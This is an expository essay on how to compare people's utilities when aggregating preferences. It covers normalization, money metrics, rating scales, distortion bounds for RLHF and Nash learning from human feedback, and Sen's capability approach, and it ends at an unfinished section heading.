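*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends normalizing utilities by their variance because this most plausibly gives everyone an "equal say". An equal say could mean that each person accounts for the same share of how much total utility varies from option to option. If people's utilities for the options are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the individual variances, so setting each variance to 1 gives everyone the same share.

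Equal variance equalizes people's typical influence, whereas equal ranges equalize their greatest possible influence, because nobody can shift the gap between any two options by more than one point. Nothing about anyone's welfare determines which kind of equality is right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator of the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, describes their search for a principled way to normalize each person's utilities as, in a certain sense, a failure.

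Neither method can measure welfare, because both would return the same numbers if Ann's feelings became a thousand times stronger. This protects everyone else from a utility monster, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 to raise a moral worry about utilitarianism. The monster gains so much from resources that utilitarianism would require everyone to sacrifice themselves for it. Normalization removes such enormous gains from the numbers, but it also hides ordinary differences in how much people have at stake, as in the Pell Grant example.

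Equal say is a respectable aim, and elections pursue it by giving each voter one vote. An AI developer could openly adopt it too, but would be wrong to say that the resulting system maximizes its users' welfare. Lehtinen (2015) similarly argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that comparisons between people concern their utilities and are not part of any voting rule. A researcher can assume a set of comparable utilities, run every rule on them, and check how often each rule picks the option with the highest total. The assumed utilities don't have to be accurate for this purpose, as long as they are the same for every rule.

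### Money

Adding up people's willingness to pay measures total welfare only if an extra dollar makes the same difference to each person's welfare, which is hard to believe. Hoping to avoid comparisons between people, economists have often ranked policies by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Greaves and Lederman reply that this test implicitly relies on a highly implausible comparison, because it treats a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor.

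If each person's utility is the logarithm of their income, someone who earns $200,000 will pay exactly ten times as much as someone who earns $20,000 for the same gain in utility. Measuring utility by willingness to pay would therefore count that gain ten times as much for the rich person, making them a utility monster. In the college example, wealthy students could easily offer more to avoid a mention of the Pell Grant than poor students could offer to read about it.

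Governments sometimes correct for this with weights. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book, a guide to evaluating public spending, assumes that the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income raised to the power 1.3, so a pound is worth about a twentieth as much to someone with ten times the income. The correction removes the average bias, but it still assumes that two people with the same income benefit equally from money. A disabled person with high costs may need it more, and a monk may hardly need it. An AI developer would also have to know users' incomes.

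### A unit made from changes to the world

Money works as a formal unit when each person's utility rises by the same amount for each dollar, whatever else they have. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask whether something more abstract could play the same role. Their "virtual commodity" is a family of transformations φ, where φ_t turns a social state x into another state, as if by adding t units of some good. Adding nothing changes nothing, and adding s units and then t units is the same as adding s + t at once. The commodity is a common unit if, for every person i,

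$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t$$

whenever the change is feasible. Handing everyone t more dollars is one example. Another multiplies all consumption by the same factor, so that a given percentage increase adds the same amount to each person's utility. One can describe either change without mentioning anyone's preferences, which makes it a measuring stick outside the people it measures.

People's utilities don't always have a common unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that, under a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when, at every social state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. If two people are dividing a fixed sum and each cares only about their own share, no change helps both, so they have no common unit. People with identical preferences can share a unit only if their utilities differ by a constant, so they have none if one person's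 utilities are twice as large as the other's. This excludes the utility monster by definition. Caradonna and Raines show when a planner can consistently treat utilities as sharing a unit, but they don't claim that the numbers reflect what anyone feels.

If a common unit exists, it supplies the unit comparability that earlier theorists had to assume. Caradonna and Raines prove that the theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers still holds when a rule has to cover only profiles with a common unit, so a planner who accepts the theorem's other conditions must add up the utilities.

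A planner who knows only people's preferences may find several common units, however. Suppose Ann and Ben will each receive the prize of the same lottery, and have these von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities:

| | $0 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

One possible unit is a one-percentage-point shift in probability from the $0 prize to the $100 prize. This shift is worth 0.01 to both Ann and Ben, so their utilities are already comparable, and adding them gives the range-normalized sum. Another possible unit is a one-point shift from $0 to $50. That shift is worth 0.009 to Ann and 0.005 to Ben, so making it equal for both requires multiplying Ben's utilities by 1.8. The choice of unit matters if the planner has to decide between a certain $50 and a two-thirds chance of $100. The certain $50 has the higher sum under the first unit, 1.40 to 1.33, but the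 gamble has the higher sum under the second, 1.87 to 1.80.

A third unit is a change that multiplies the probability of every prize above $0 by the same factor, with the extra probability coming from the $0 prize. This multiplies everyone's utility by that factor, which adds the same amount to the logarithm of each person's utility. Adding up these logarithms ranks options the same way the Nash product does. Seemingly competing rules are therefore the same sum in different units. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for people who maximize expected utility and have sufficiently varied preferences, these types of unit and their mixtures are the only ones. This rules out most possible scales, but choosing among the rest still requires a value judgment.

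Adding up money can fail even on these modest terms. Economists often measure a household's welfare by how much money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. In one example with three households, a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods. With a common unit that treats equal percentage changes in consumption as equal gains, the total loss is 0.65 for the first tax and 0.88 for the second, so the first is better. By the money measure, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the second tax looks better, but there is no common unit in which those money amounts measure everyone's utility.

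### Do people's ratings mean the same thing?

Survey researchers ask people directly how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. In List's terms, the answers are outward signs of utility. These answers are comparable only if people use the scale in the same way, and they often don't.

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed a correction called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves and several imaginary people described in short passages. If one respondent rates an imaginary person 7 and another rates the same person 5, the researchers infer that the first tends to give higher ratings. In their main example, people in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had ruled for 71 years. The correction reversed this order, placing Mexico above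 China.

This method works only if everyone understands the descriptions of imaginary people in the same way and rates those people by the same standard they use for themselves. Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in 2011, using older English people's reports of their physical and mental functioning, and their main tests rejected both.

The economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, broadened the method to calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. Some are vignettes and others are simple visual judgments. Suppose two such questions get typical answers of 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, but Ann answers 40 and 60. She squeezes her answers toward the middle and uses half the usual spread. If she does the same when she rates her life, her 55 corresponds to a typical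 person's 60:

$$\frac{55-25}{0.5} = 60$$

Here 0.5 is how much she compresses the scale, and 25 is the answer she would give where a typical person says 0. Among about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use, which correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed the results of some standard analyses but not others. An AI developer could easily add a few such questions to any rating task. The answers would help correct for differences in how people report their feelings, but they wouldn't show whether two people with the same corrected answer feel the same.

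Comparisons of average happiness can also mislead if the steps between answers are unequal. Suppose 40% of one group are very happy, 30% are pretty happy and 30% are not too happy, while everyone in another group is pretty happy. Scoring the answers 3, 2 and 1 gives the first group the higher average, 2.1 against 2. But if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is twice as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", the scores should be 4, 3 and 1, and the second group has the higher average, 3 against 2.8. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that plausible changes of scale could reverse the standard results in all of them. Their tests also consistently rejected the assumption that different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way.

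*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) provides evidence on the other side, from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. The less satisfied people said they were with their job, partner or neighborhood, the more likely they were to leave later. The relationship was close to linear, and a single rating predicted behavior better than a combination of economic and social facts.

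A nearly straight line suggests that the steps on these scales are roughly equal, at least as a guide to behavior, which weakens Bond and Lang's objection. It also shows that people don't pick numbers in wholly private ways, since ratings chosen that way would predict little. But people decide whether to quit a job by weighing it against their own alternatives, so a utility monster would give the same ratings as anyone else and quit at the same point. Ratings are therefore useful for comparing people who are broadly alike, but they don't resolve Jevons's objection.

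### Can an AI make the comparison?

A single AI judge could avoid one of these problems by reading about everyone's situation and estimating how much each person stands to gain, which would put all the scores on the same scale. But differences between people can still affect the scores through what the model reads. Pearce notes that people vary in how expressively they talk about their feelings, so a model may mistake a vivid writer for someone with more at stake.

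Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Well-Being with Large Language Models*, had four language models estimate the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts about them. The models captured broad patterns, such as links with income and health, but were less accurate for countries underrepresented in their training data. An AI that compared users with these estimates would misjudge some populations more than others. The researchers scored the models against people's own ratings, so even a model that predicted those ratings perfectly would reproduce any differences in how people use the scale.

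Models may also weight some people more heavily than others. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that this result depended on forcing a choice, because the model usually rated the outcomes equally good when allowed to. A model whose weights depend on the form of the question needs testing before anyone relies on it. There is no answer key for such a test, but a developer can check whether the model's comparisons agree with those of many human judges, stay the same when the wording changes, and change when the two people's names or nationalities are swapped.

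## How much welfare is lost when an AI sees only rankings?

Measuring how strongly people prefer things takes extra questions, and putting their answers on one scale takes assumptions that no data can fully confirm. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much welfare an AI loses by using rankings alone. In 2006, the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure of this loss, which they called distortion. It is the worst-case ratio between the highest total utility that any option offers and the total utility of the option a rule picks:

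$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup_{u}\frac{\max_x W_u(x)}{W_u(f(R_u))}$$

Here u ranges over all utility profiles the analysis allows, and W_u(x) is the total utility of option x. R_u stands for the rankings those utilities produce, and f(R_u) is the option the rule picks from them. If the rule uses chance, the denominator is the expected total. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best option, and a distortion of 4 means it may achieve only a quarter of the best possible total.

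### A near-even split

Suppose 51 people prefer A to B, 49 prefer B to A, and each person's utilities for the two options are nonnegative and add up to 1. A majority vote picks A. In the worst case, A's supporters barely prefer it and value both options at about 0.5, while the other 49 people value B at 1 and A at 0. Total utility is then about 25.5 for A and 74.5 for B, so B would have provided about 2.92 times as much welfare. If B were picked instead, the worst-case ratio would be about 3.08, so no rule that always picks the same option from these rankings has a better worst case than the majority vote.

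A coin toss does better, with a ratio of at most 1.51. Its expected total is always 50, because each person's two utilities add up to 1, and neither option can have a total above 75.5.

These results depend heavily on what the analysis assumes about each person's utilities:

| Assumption about each person's utilities | Worst-case ratio for the majority vote |
|---|---|
| The favorite is worth 1 and the other option 0 | 1 |
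| The favorite is worth 1 and the other option anything from 0 to 1 | 1.96 |
| The two utilities add up to 1 | 2.92 |
| Both utilities lie between 0 and 1 | No limit |

In the last case, A's supporters might value it at almost nothing. Each row puts people on a common scale in a different way, so we can measure distortion only if we have already solved the problem of comparing them. In the first row, the majority vote is perfect only because the assumption gives everyone the same stake.

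### More options, larger losses

With many options, large losses are possible even if each person's utilities add up to 1. The plurality rule picks the option with the most first places. If there are n people and m options, the winner is the favorite of at least n/m people. Each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its total utility is at least n/m². No option can have a total utility above n, so the distortion of plurality is at most m². Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, cite a proof that no deterministic rule improves on this bound by more than a constant factor.

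The Borda count has no finite bound on its distortion. Suppose half the people rank four options A, B, C, D and the other half rank them D, B, C, A. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, B wins with an average of 2 points, against 1.5 for A and for D. If everyone values their favorite at 1 and everything else at 0, B is worth nothing to anyone. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) considers such results a drawback of the classical framework, because the framework favors plurality, a rule that social choice theorists widely disregard.

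Lotteries reduce the worst-case loss to a factor of roughly the square root of m. An example with 1,000 people and 100 options shows why they can't do much better. Ten of the options are the favorites of 100 people each. One of the ten might be worth 1 to its supporters, while everyone else values all 100 options at about 0.01. That option has a total of 109, and the others have 9 each, but the rankings don't show which of the ten it is. An equal lottery among the ten has an expected total of 19, which is 5.7 times lower than 109. An uneven lottery could do worse, because it might rarely pick the valuable option.

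The bounds are much smaller if people and options have positions in a common space, such as a political spectrum, and people prefer the options nearest to them. Distortion then compares total distances rather than total utilities. Suppose A and B are one unit apart and people split evenly between them. A's supporters might all be at the midpoint and B's supporters at B itself. The average distance is then 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 3. In 2020, Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule whose ratio never exceeds 3 for any number of options, and no deterministic rule can guarantee less.

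This assumption restricts what people can want. If Ann likes both x and y, and Ben likes x, then Ben must be fairly close to y and can't strongly dislike it. Real users can easily agree about one chatbot answer and disagree about another. The bound of 3 also requires full rankings. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* (Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, 2024) proves that if each person makes only t comparisons, the ratio grows in proportion to m/t. *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences* (2024) proves that the ratio has no upper limit for a deterministic rule that must select three or more options at once from rankings alone, even if everyone stands on a single line.

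### Why mistakes help

In the classical model, people never make mistakes, so a choice between two options reveals nothing about how much the person cares. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, all of which lie between 0 and 1:

$$P(x \succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

The parameter η sets how reliably people pick the option they value more. At η = 0 they choose at random, and as η grows their mistakes disappear. If someone choosing between a response worth 0 and a response worth 1 picks the worse one 1% of the time, η is ln 99, or about 4.6.

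Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to η/2 when η is large. This holds even with an unlimited number of people.

The proof uses a population in which the comparisons give no information about which response has the highest average utility. With η = 4.6, suppose 18.7% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special response, and the majority picks it 39% of the time because they value the others only slightly more. It therefore wins exactly half its comparisons, as does every other response. Its average utility is 0.187, against 0.081 for the others, so a rule that can only guess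 does worse by a factor of about 2.3.

Bradley–Terry training without a penalty for drifting from the original model picks the Borda winner, as the first section explained. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is greater than D(η) but no greater than D(η) squared. For large η, it lies between about η and a multiple of η². The table shows what this means for different levels of reliability:

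| Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | η | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 12% | 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 12.0 |

A guarantee of 2.34 means achieving at least 43% of the best possible average utility. That is a modest loss for a worst case, and it doesn't grow with the number of responses. The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because people's mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are. A developer who replaces split judgments with the majority's pick discards that information.

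The improvement over the classical bounds depends on η being the same for everyone. Under this assumption, two people who choose equally reliably have the same amount at stake, which is an interpersonal comparison. If some people make fewer mistakes only because they are more careful, their preferences will count for more than they should.

The same analysis applies to rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry formula. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model could therefore be worth only about 1/η as much to the average user as another model on the list.

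### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, achieves the best possible guarantee. It sets up a game between two models instead of giving each response a score. Each model produces a response, and the model whose response people prefer wins. The goal of training is the game's equilibrium, a model that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. For a single prompt, the result is a probability distribution over responses that voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

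In the first section's example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against A, for example, the lottery loses by 1 vote when it picks B and wins by 7 when it picks C, so its average margin is zero. The same is true against B and C. As Halpern and colleagues note, if one response beats every other, the lottery always picks it. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the result, but adding near-copies can.

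The proof of the guarantee is short. The S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve lies between two straight lines, which means that

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\left(\tfrac14\,u(x)-\frac{1}{4D(\eta)}\,u(y)\right)$$

Let x come from the Nash model and y from the model with the highest average utility. The Nash model wins at least half the time, so the average of the left side is at least zero. The average of the right side is therefore also at least zero, so the best model's average utility is at most D(η) times the Nash model's. The proof for Bradley–Terry training uses this kind of inequality twice, so D(η) appears squared.

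### Staying close to the original model

When developers limit how far training can move the model, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best model within that limit. Ordinary RLHF can do far worse. Suppose η is 4.6 and there are three responses. 96% of people value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4% value only b, at 1. Almost every recorded comparison involves c, but the original model hardly ever produces c, so training can only choose between a and b. Against c, b wins 4.9% of the time and a wins 4.6%, so the fitted reward ranks b above a, although a's average utility is five times as high. Nash learning compares a with b directly, and a wins 70% of the time. With η = 10 and a smaller minority, the same construction raises the ratio of a's average utility to b's from five to 500.

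The example works because the comparison data are so unlike what the model produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential losses. When the responses being compared come from the original model, RLHF with a cap on the fitted rewards has a distortion proportional to η, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When the responses come from a different source, the distortion in a typical case grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a response is in one source than in the other, which is about 14 for a ratio of a million. Developers who collect comparisons of their current model's outputs therefore avoid most of this problem without changing the training method.

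### Losses on real ratings

Worst-case bounds don't show how much welfare a typical system loses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, estimated losses from the ratings that 3,369 people gave four coffees in a public tasting. They treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, generated one comparison per person, and trained several methods on these comparisons. In the main test, each comparison favored the coffee the person had rated higher, unless the two ratings tied, so the bound above didn't limit the loss. For each of six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age or coffee expertise, they compared the welfare a method achieved with that of the best single lottery for that group.

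A second test used six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Here the ratings came from a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, playing 16 different personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-affected group:

| Method | Coffee | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, same lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal lottery, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Lotteries adapted to each user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

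With Nash learning, the worst-affected group of coffee drinkers got 78% of the welfare that its own best lottery would have given it. The untrained lottery gave that group more welfare, because training raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. For the chatbot answers, the untrained lottery did worst, in part because it picked one of two factually wrong answers a third of the time.

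These figures don't isolate the welfare lost because an AI doesn't know how strong people's preferences are. Groups want different things, so an AI that knew everyone's exact utilities would still disappoint some of them if it had to use one lottery for everyone. The researchers' method avoids part of this conflict by maintaining a lottery for each group and giving a user who belongs to several groups a blend of those groups' lotteries. If half the users value only x and half value only y, any single lottery has an average utility of 0.5, but an AI that can tell the users apart achieves 1. An AI that allocates kidneys or sets a shared policy can't personalize like this.

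A ratio of totals also doesn't show who loses. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. They summarize a model's behavior with one number for each feature, and a developer can use these numbers to calculate every person's gain or loss. The developer can then maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group.

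### How much a few questions gain

Amanatidis and colleagues studied what happens if a rule has everyone's full ranking and can also ask each person a few questions about the value of particular options. Later papers found the best possible guarantee for any fixed number of questions. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) proved that with λ questions per person, the distortion of a deterministic rule must be at least of order m^(1/λ). Ebadian and Shah (2025), in *Every Bit Helps*, found a method that achieves this, or better if there are fewer people than options. The last column ignores constant factors:

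| Questions per person | Order of distortion | With 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deterministic rule, utilities add up to 1) | m² | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | m | 1,000 |
| 2 | m^(1/2) | 32 |
| 3 | m^(1/3) | 10 |
| 4 | m^(1/4) | 5.6 |

The first few questions reduce distortion the most. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove in *Beyond the worst case* (2023) that, to keep distortion below a fixed limit as options are added, the number of questions must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of options.

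Amanatidis and colleagues give a method in which the number of questions per person is about the square of that logarithm. The AI first asks what a person's favorite option is worth, then searches down their ranking for the last option worth at least half as much. Each question halves the part of the list left to search, so 1,000 options take about ten questions. The AI repeats the search for a quarter, an eighth and so on. After ten searches, it has the value of every important option to within a factor of two. The guarantee still holds if answers are wrong by a constant factor, which matters because people report values imprecisely.

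However, the answers must already be on a scale that everyone shares. Asking "Is x at least twice as good as y for you?" avoids this requirement, but the proof for such questions assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1.

With a large population, the type of question matters more than the number of questions. Suppose an AI asks each user whether a response is worth more to them than a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1. Someone who values it at 0.3 will say yes 30% of the time, so the share of people who say yes equals the average utility. Amanatidis and colleagues describe a method by Umang Bhaskar and colleagues that uses random thresholds this way and whose distortion approaches 1 as the population grows. In the earlier example where every comparison was a coin toss, 18.7% of people would say yes to the special response and 8.1% to any other. About 400 answers per response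 would reliably distinguish the special response from the others, which no number of single comparisons could do.

People may struggle to judge whether a response is worth more than 0.3. Ge and colleagues note that people can more easily say whether a preference is strong or weak, and that many datasets already contain such labels. A single well-chosen threshold also helps when there are many options. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (2024) cites a result that asking each person which of m options they value above that threshold is enough for a distortion of order √m.

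These questions are most useful when a minority may have much more at stake than the majority, as in the Pell Grant example. They add little when nearly everyone has the same favorite response. Brodkey and colleagues prove that in this case comparisons alone achieve almost the best possible welfare, provided that the limit on training allows the model to give the favorite response. An AI could also predict people's values instead of asking for them. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) studies rules that do better when the predictions are accurate but keep most or all of their worst-case guarantee when the predictions are wrong.

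## Can information about people's capabilities replace information about their utilities?

Distortion measures only losses in total utility. Sen, who had brought richer utility information into social choice theory, came to doubt that utility information of any kind was enough. Sen's 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* proposed also considering what people can do, such as move about, eat properly and take part in community life. A planner can observe many of these things without knowing what anyone feels.

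### Why utility and goods both miss something

Sen tested three established rules on the case of a disabled person. Two of them, utilitarianism and leximin, use utilities. The third, Rawls's Difference Principle, gives priority to whoever has the fewest primary goods. Primary goods are things every rational person presumably wants, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect.

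Suppose Ann and Dan have $100 to share and are equal in other primary goods. Dan uses a wheelchair, and any sum of money gives him half as much utility as it would give Ann: √m for Ann and ½√m for Dan. Now suppose instead that Dan has a cheerful disposition, which adds a constant 3.54 to his utility, so that he and Ann are equally happy with $50 each. The rules then give Dan these amounts:

| Rule | Dan's share if he is unhappy | Dan's share if he is content |
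|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | $20 | $20 |
| Leximin on utilities | $80 | $50 |
| Difference Principle | $50 | $50 |

Utilitarianism gives Dan less because he gets less out of each dollar. Leximin helps him only while he is miserable. The Difference Principle ignores his disability because he has the same goods as Ann. If we still think that a contented Dan should get help with moving about, we need a reason that none of these theories provides. Sen concluded that the reason must be that Dan lacks a basic capability.

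Sen argued that primary goods are only means, and that differences in health, climate and even body size affect what people can do with them. Utility does describe an effect on the person, but it covers only their mental reaction. Sen's claim was that the two together still leave something out, not that either is irrelevant.

### Functionings, capability sets and Nussbaum's list

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings they could really achieve if they chose to. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use a standard example to show the difference. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving have the same functioning, because both are undernourished. But only the fasting person's capability set includes being well nourished.

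Whether a resource enlarges someone's capability set depends on conversion factors, which can be personal (such as reading skills), social (such as norms about girls' schooling) or environmental. A bicycle lets someone reach many more places in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but few more in a desert.

Sen never fixed a list of the capabilities that matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum did, and named ten central ones:

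- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- living in relation to other species
- play
- control over one's environment

Nussbaum derives her list of ten capabilities from an idea of human dignity and holds that governments must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each. Ratti and Graves note that it isn't clear where the threshold lies.

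### Adaptive preferences

Dan's cheerfulness was a matter of temperament. A more troubling possibility is that people are content because they have given up hoping for more. The argument from adaptive preferences has four premises:

1. What people want, and how satisfied they feel, depends partly on what they have learned to expect.
2. People who have long lived with deprivation therefore often want less, or feel more satisfied, than others would in their place.
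3. This adjustment neither ends the deprivation nor weakens their claim to a remedy.
4. A rule that uses only utilities can't distinguish someone who has adjusted in this way from someone who lacks nothing.

Such a rule will therefore neglect some of the people with the strongest claims. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies the argument to AI: a system that learns from people's preferences may be learning from the effects of entrenched discrimination.

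To support the first two premises, Sen often cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were generally the more deprived group. The survey can't show whether the widows felt better or used the words differently. The calibration questions described earlier could correct for different uses of words, but not for a real change in feeling.

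The third premise is the most controversial. Someone who loses the use of their legs may build a good life around other activities, and their satisfaction may accurately reflect how well that life is going. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that dismissing disabled people's satisfaction as adaptation unfairly discounts their testimony. Calling a preference adaptive also requires already having a view about what the person is missing. The argument can therefore show that utilities may mislead, but not which capabilities matter.

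This is also why critics call the approach paternalistic. An expert who says that Dan needs mobility, when Dan says he is fine, seems to be overruling him about his own life. Defenders reply that the goal is to provide capabilities, not to impose functionings. Someone who can eat may still fast, and Dan may stay at home even if the town becomes accessible. Defenders also argue that taking adapted preferences at face value isn't neutral, because it treats people's adjustment to deprivation as a reason to leave them deprived.

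The first reply works well when an extra option costs nothing. But if a town spends money on ramps when Dan would rather have had the cash, it has made a choice for him, even if he never has to use the ramps. An AI that divides a limited budget can't avoid such choices.

### What Arrow's framework has to give up

The ramps also show where capabilities conflict with Arrow's framework. The framework needs one more condition, Harsanyi's *Pareto indifference*, under which two options are equally good if everyone has the same utility in both. Blackorby and Bossert state the welfarism theorem: if there are at least three options and the domain is unrestricted, a rule satisfies Pareto indifference and independence exactly when a single ordering of lists of utilities determines every social ranking.

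To see why, suppose that x and y give Ann and Ben utilities of (9, 2) and (4, 5) in one profile, and that a and b give them the same utilities in another. Because the domain is unrestricted, it includes a third profile in which x and a both give (9, 2), while y and b both give (4, 5). In that profile, Pareto indifference makes x as good as a and y as good as b, so the rule must rank x against y as it ranks a against b. By independence, it must rank x against y in the first profile as it ranks a against b in the second. If x and y overlap with a and b, the proof uses an additional option, which is why there must be at least three options.

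Now let x be a plan to build ramps and y a plan to give everyone a small refund, and suppose that Ann and Dan would each have a utility of 7 under either plan. A planner who prefers x because it lets Dan move about violates Pareto indifference. The political theorist Robert Goodin supported that condition with the principle that one option can be better for society only if it is better for someone. Without this principle, as Blackorby and Bossert put it, we risk "empty gestures" that benefit nobody. Sen could accept Goodin's principle but reply that the ramps *are* better for Dan, because Dan's utility doesn't fully measure how well off he is.

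A second way out is to restrict the domain. Roberts points out that an unrestricted domain is reasonable only if the descriptions of the options don't determine people's utilities. If the description of y already implies that Dan is badly off, the rule needn't cover a profile that gives him a high utility in y. But this treats utility as an objective measure of well-being, so it resolves the conflict by changing what the utility numbers mean.

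Giving up independence allows a compromise. Roberts describes a "money metric", which measures how well off someone is by the income that would leave them equally well off in a benchmark condition, such as full health. If a person in poor health with $30,000 would be equally well off in full health with $20,000, the planner treats them as having $20,000. This takes health into account and respects each person's trade-offs, but the planner has to use preferences about options that may not be available. The method still ranks the ramps and the refund equally, and it remains vulnerable to adaptation. If Dan has stopped minding that he can't walk, he would give up little income to be able to, so the method treats him as almost as well off as Ann.

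### Comparing people without comparing their feelings

Suppose a planner replaces utilities with an index of capabilities, which scores Ann's and Dan's situations by the same public standard. Jevons's hypothetical mind that feels everything a thousand times more strongly gets no special treatment, because the index doesn't count feelings. The planner can tell who is worse off and by how much, and so can use sums as well as minimums. Sen notes that one can use an index of basic capabilities either to give priority to the person with the lowest score or to measure claims by how much help would raise the index.

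With such an index, a chatbot in the Pell Grant example could also decide to mention the grant without measuring anyone's irritation. Mentioning it could make college possible for a low-income student, while leaving it out would not give a wealthy student any new options.

Ranking options by their lowest index score produces no cycles and no dictator, and the ranking of two options depends only on those two. The rule is consistent with Arrow's theorem in its original terms because it violates weak Pareto: it may rank x above y even when everyone prefers y. If we apply the Pareto condition to index scores instead of preferences, the rule meets all the conditions. In both cases, observations alone don't show that a point on the index should count equally for everyone. That is a moral judgment, but the designer can state it openly and others can dispute it.

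### The problem of weights

An index must combine several capabilities into one number, so the problem of aggregation arises again for a single person. Suppose Dan scores 2 for mobility and 8 for education, while Cara scores 6 and 5. Dan is worse off overall if mobility has more than three sevenths of the weight, and Cara is worse off if it has less. A planner who wants to help the worst-off person can't identify them without choosing weights. *Liberal Resourcism* describes this as a fundamental problem for any theory of justice that judges advantage on several dimensions. It gives the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and health, as an example of a practical solution.

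Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, apply social choice theory to the problem by treating each dimension as a voter. If the rankings of three possible lives by health, education and mobility follow the same pattern as the rankings of Condorcet's three people, majority voting among the dimensions produces a cycle. If each dimension provides only a ranking, Arrow's theorem applies, and any rule that meets his other conditions must let one dimension always prevail.

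Sen expected people to settle the weights partly through broadly shared preferences and partly through social conventions, and he accepted that the weights would vary between cultures. This raises the question of whose weights to use when people from different cultures share one system.

### The Pattanaik–Xu theorem

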